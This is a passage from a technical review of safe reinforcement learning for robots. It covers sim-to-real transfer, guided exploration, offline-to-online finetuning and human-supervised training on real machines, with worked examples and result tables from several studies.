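D is the average distance between the simulated and the real next state, and L is how sharply expected future cost can change with the state. With γ = 0.99, L = 10 and D = 0.01, the last term is 9.9, so the simulated cost must be at most about 15 to guarantee a real cost of no more than 25.

Nobody can measure D without data from the real system. *SPiDR* therefore computes each next state with several simulators that have different physics, and adds λ times the variance of their predictions to the cost. Suppose a car at 4 m/s brakes for 0.1 seconds, and three simulators use decelerations of 4, 5 and 6 m/s². They predict speeds of 3.6, 3.5 and 3.4 m/s. The variance is about 0.007, so λ = 100 adds about 0.7 to the cost. If the car coasts without friction, all three predict 4 m/s and the extra cost is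 zero. The policy learns to avoid manoeuvres whose outcome depends on the unknown physics.

As and colleagues tested policies trained in simulation on two real machines, running five trials per policy on a remote-controlled car and ten on a four-legged Unitree Go1. Ordinary domain randomisation met the constraint in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on both machines. *SPiDR* met the constraint on both. It also earned more reward on the car, because it drove more slowly and didn't overshoot the target.

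The guarantee holds only if the added cost covers the actual discrepancy between the simulators and the real system. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, such as a wet patch on the floor, their predictions can agree and all be wrong. In one simulated race-car test, the training simulator left out effects that the test simulator included, and *SPiDR* was the only method to stay within the budget. This result is encouraging, but it does not show that disagreement among simulators will reveal every omission. Simulating a wider range of physics would cover more real systems but also make the policy more cautious.

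### A guide for the first real trials

The policies in these tests had stopped learning before they reached the real machine. A robot that keeps learning there faces new risks from exploration. To reduce these risks, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (*Learning to be Safe*, 2020) trained a safety critic on one set of simulated tasks and used it to restrict exploration on new ones, which reduced falls and dropped objects.

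*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) transfers a whole policy instead. In a simulator or laboratory, a "guide" policy learns to move around safely without being given a particular task. The guide then collects the first data on the real system, and a second policy, the student, learns the task from that data.

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended this method to systems whose physics differ from the simulator's. One way they prepared the guide was to disturb its commands during training:

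command sent = (1 − α) × guide's command + α × random noise

With α = 0.29, a command of 0.5 and noise of −0.3, the robot receives about 0.27. A heavier robot or a slippery floor also changes the result of a command, so practice with noise can prepare the guide for both.

They ran the guides on 64 combinations of mass and friction, each between 0.5 and 1.5 times its training value. The table shows costs for a guide trained without noise and one trained with α = 0.29.

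| Layout | Budget | No noise: average | No noise: worst | Noise: average | Noise: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hazard | 5 | 316.7 | 805.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 hazards | 8 | 268.6 | 862.6 | 18.1 | 95.7 |
| 8 hazards, 8 vases | 25 | 89.3 | 536.9 | 168.2 | 859.0 |

Noise made the guide safe for all 64 combinations in the simplest layout, but more dangerous in the hardest one. Zubia and colleagues caution that these figures come from a single batch of guides, so they do not show how much noise is best. By the accompanying theorem, a guide that is safe under large enough changes in the simulator's physics will be safe on the real system. Such a guide may not exist, and there is no general formula for how much noise would produce it.

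During training, the student controls the robot until the first safety violation in each episode, and then the guide takes over for the rest of the episode. This limits the damage but doesn't prevent the first violation. For one type of student, guides trained with noise reduced the safety cost of the first round of training by 75% to 92% on average over the 64 combinations. In the worst combination, one guide reduced it by only 6%.

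A guide that is safe on its own may be bad at rescuing a student. Standing still, for example, is safe from a safe starting point but does not take a robot out of a hazard. The noise-trained guide for the one-hazard layout was safe everywhere on its own, yet it gave another type of student a very poor start under some physics settings. With a better guide, a student in the five-hazard layout was almost completely safe from the start, even with 1.5 times the mass and half the friction. All of these "real systems" were simulated.

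### Starting from an easier task or an unconstrained policy

*CRAX* tests two other ways to prepare a learner for a hard task. A curriculum splits the training data equally among the easy, middle and hard levels. In the transfer experiment, ordinary PPO first trains a policy on the hard level without regard to cost, and a method with a cost budget then trains that policy further for the second half of training. The table compares both with training on the hard level throughout.

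| Task | Curriculum | Transfer from unconstrained PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | No improvement | No improvement |
| Reacher Reach | Better for all methods except PID Lagrangian | All methods except FOCOPS broke the budget |
| Walker Pathway | Better | Better |
| Humanoid Height | Better | No benefit |

In Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot has to step around hazards, direct training made the robot so cautious that it left much of its budget unused. A robot that could already walk made better use of the budget. In Reacher Reach, a two-link arm has to reach a target without passing over hazards. The unconstrained policy had probably learned to reach straight across them, and most methods could not correct this in the remaining half of training.

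A competent starting policy can therefore introduce unsafe behavior, so a designer should check how much it violates the safety constraints before it controls a real machine. The experiment compares only final policies, so it does not show whether either approach reduces the total number of violations during training.

### Recordings with few accidents

Recordings of a real machine avoid the errors of a simulator but usually contain few accidents. Offline learning fits a policy to such recordings without new trials. Because the recordings don't show what other actions would do, offline methods for constrained problems typically raise their estimates of how much those actions would violate the constraints. The policy then stays close to what the recordings cover, and further improvement requires new trials.

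Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, studied what happens when these trials begin. They identified two problems:

- **The cost estimates are wrong.** Most recorded actions have no cost, so the critic gives nearly all of them a low estimate, while it gives unfamiliar actions a high one. On recorded data from one driving task, the estimates had a rank correlation of −0.43 with the actual costs, so they tended to rate the cheaper actions as more costly.
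- **The weight on cost does not carry over.** On a task called BallCircle, one offline method ended with a weight λ of about 1,500, but online learning needed about 0.65. Keeping the high value would have stifled exploration, and starting from zero led to violations until λ had grown.

Their method, Marvel, re-estimates the offline policy's reward and cost from the same recordings before any new trial, leaving out the extra cost for unfamiliar actions. It then adjusts λ with a PID controller whose gains increase when the cost is over budget. The table shows the cost per episode before the switch to online training and a fifth of the way through it, with a budget of 20. CPQ and BEAR-lag are the offline methods.

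| Task | Offline policy | Direct continuation | Marvel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle (CPQ) | 11.0 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| BallRun (CPQ) | 3.0 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| CarCircle (CPQ) | 14.0 | 71.1 | 18.8 |
| CarRun (CPQ) | 72.0 | 64.4 | 17.0 |
| AntCircle (CPQ) | 39.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah (CPQ) | 17.0 | 180.5 | 19.2 |
| BallCircle (BEAR-lag) | 19.0 | 101.9 | 19.2 |
| CarRun (BEAR-lag) | 17.0 | 38.1 | 60.0 |

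Six of the eight offline policies were within the budget. Direct continuation put five of those six over it, one of them at nine times the limit. Marvel exceeded the budget only once. Both methods controlled λ in the same way, so the difference comes from the corrected estimates. The table probably understates the harm, because it records costs after 300 episodes for the first five tasks in the CPQ group other than AntCircle, and after 2,400 for AntCircle and HalfCheetah. Chen and colleagues note that Marvel's cost may spike at the beginning.

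In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) counted failures throughout the switch, but only those that a person has to put right, such as a broken object or a ball that has rolled out of reach. Before online training, they recorded successful attempts, recoveries from near-failures, and failures. A world model trained on the successes and failures predicts a few steps ahead. If the predicted risk is too high, a recovery policy replaces the proposed action.

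In four simulated tasks, this reduced failed episodes by an average of 43.6% compared with the same learner without protection. The protected learner still failed in 879 to 3,393 episodes per task over a million steps. On a real arm, failures over 50 training episodes per task fell by an average of 73.1%. One task involved an obstacle that a person moved at random, and another involved a ball on uneven turf.

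The real-arm comparison counts time steps in failure, so one long collision can count for more than several short ones. It also leaves out the failures that the researchers staged by deliberately steering the arm into them, which took 10 to 20 minutes per task. Staged failures can be slow and use cheap objects, so they are probably better than accidents during training. They also provide examples that recordings of normal operation lack. SAFER similarly needed unsafe examples to learn safe skills.

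### Learning on the real machine under supervision

A person can also watch the robot learn and take over before a mistake does damage. If a supervisor needs half a second to react, an arm moving at 0.3 m/s travels 15 cm in that time, and one moving at 2 m/s travels a metre. Supervision therefore works best with limits on the robot's speed, force and workspace.

*Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) limits a robot's torque when training moves from the simulator to the real robot, and raises the limit once the robot has operated safely. The method assumes that violations at low torque do less damage. In Azimi and colleagues' tests of trained policies, an attempt on the real robot ended if the gripper left a set workspace, and a picking attempt also ended after more than ten failed grasps.

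Limits can also prevent a robot from learning a task. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL-100* that experiments with SERL and HIL-SERL, two well-known systems for learning on real robots, typically restricted wrist rotation and kept the hand's motion nearly flat. These restrictions make learning safer and faster, but tasks such as pouring a drink require the robot to tilt its hand.

In HIL-SERL, a person corrects the robot during training and the learner uses the corrections as data. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares it with a new method, PACT, on five real tasks. The averages are:

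| Method | Training time | Steps under human control | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 80.7 minutes | 47.1% | 58.0% |
| PACT | 63.0 minutes | 32.3% | 82.5% |

So a person controlled the robot for roughly 38 minutes per task with HIL-SERL and 20 minutes with PACT. On the hardest task, assembly, PACT reached 62.5% success in 122 minutes, while HIL-SERL reached 10% in 140 minutes.

Other recent systems automate part of the supervision. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports that it needed 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL on five real tasks and raised average success by 8.6%. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), still lets a person override the robot as a separate safety layer.

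The intervention rate falls when the policy improves, but also when the supervisor misses mistakes, so a low rate doesn't prove that training was safe. To compare safety, researchers would also have to report accidents that happened despite supervision. Human corrections can be poor as well, a problem that *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) addresses on eight real tasks.

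Preparation and resets add to the human effort. In *Res-HIL* (2026), collecting 100 demonstrations took about 30 minutes for fitting a peg into a hole and 60 minutes for handling a cable. After each attempt, someone or something has to put the objects back. An automatic reset saves labour, but it fails if an object breaks or falls out of reach.

Lei and colleagues limit the robot's exploration time by training it in three stages. The robot first imitates demonstrations, then improves through offline updates on recordings of its own attempts, and finally learns online for a short time. Success across the tasks averaged 67.8% for their stronger imitation baseline and 91.8% after the offline stage. The final policies succeeded in all 1,000 evaluation trials. Lei and colleagues call the online stage the most resource-intensive because of tuning, resets and approvals.

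The offline stage does not remove all risk, since the robot still has to act between updates to produce new recordings. The perfect record covers only finished policies, and its 250 successes in a row on one task are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.2%.

### Does fast simulation make sample efficiency unimportant?

Azimi and colleagues remark that sample efficiency matters mainly if it affects training time. This is largely right for training in a fast simulator. In *CRAX*, PPO completed 500 million steps of the reaching task in 13 minutes, while a real arm would need months. SAC often needs fewer steps to learn, but it took 41 minutes to run the same number, so it would have to learn in less than a third as many steps as PPO to finish first. A less sample-efficient algorithm also commits more safety violations while it learns, but these harm nobody in a simulator.

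The argument fails where the simulator leaves out what the controller has to learn. Contact is a common example. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) concerns a robot hand with 16 controllable joints, for which small differences in finger timing or the first slip of an object can decide the outcome. Accurate simulation reduces the number of real trials, but the hand still has to adapt on the real machine, where each mistake takes up robot time and requires a reset. Azimi and colleagues' picking results were nearly perfect in simulation but very uneven on the real arm.

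A learned world model can sometimes replace a physics simulator. *World4RL* (2025) trains one on robot recordings and then improves a policy inside it without further real trials. Training the model took 20 hours on four graphics processors, and each task took about six more hours on one. The improved policies had the highest average success rate on six real tasks. But such a model can be wrong about anything the recordings do not cover, including most accidents.

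Wear changes the machine after the simulator is built. If a drone's braking weakens from 5 to 3.5 m/s², more simulated practice at 5 m/s² does not help, and only new measurements can reveal the change. People are harder still to simulate, because they may change their behaviour in response to the robot as it learns. In both cases, the missing data have to come from the real system. If the risk per trial is the same, a learner that needs 1,000 trials to adapt exposes people and equipment to ten times as many risky attempts as one that needs 100.
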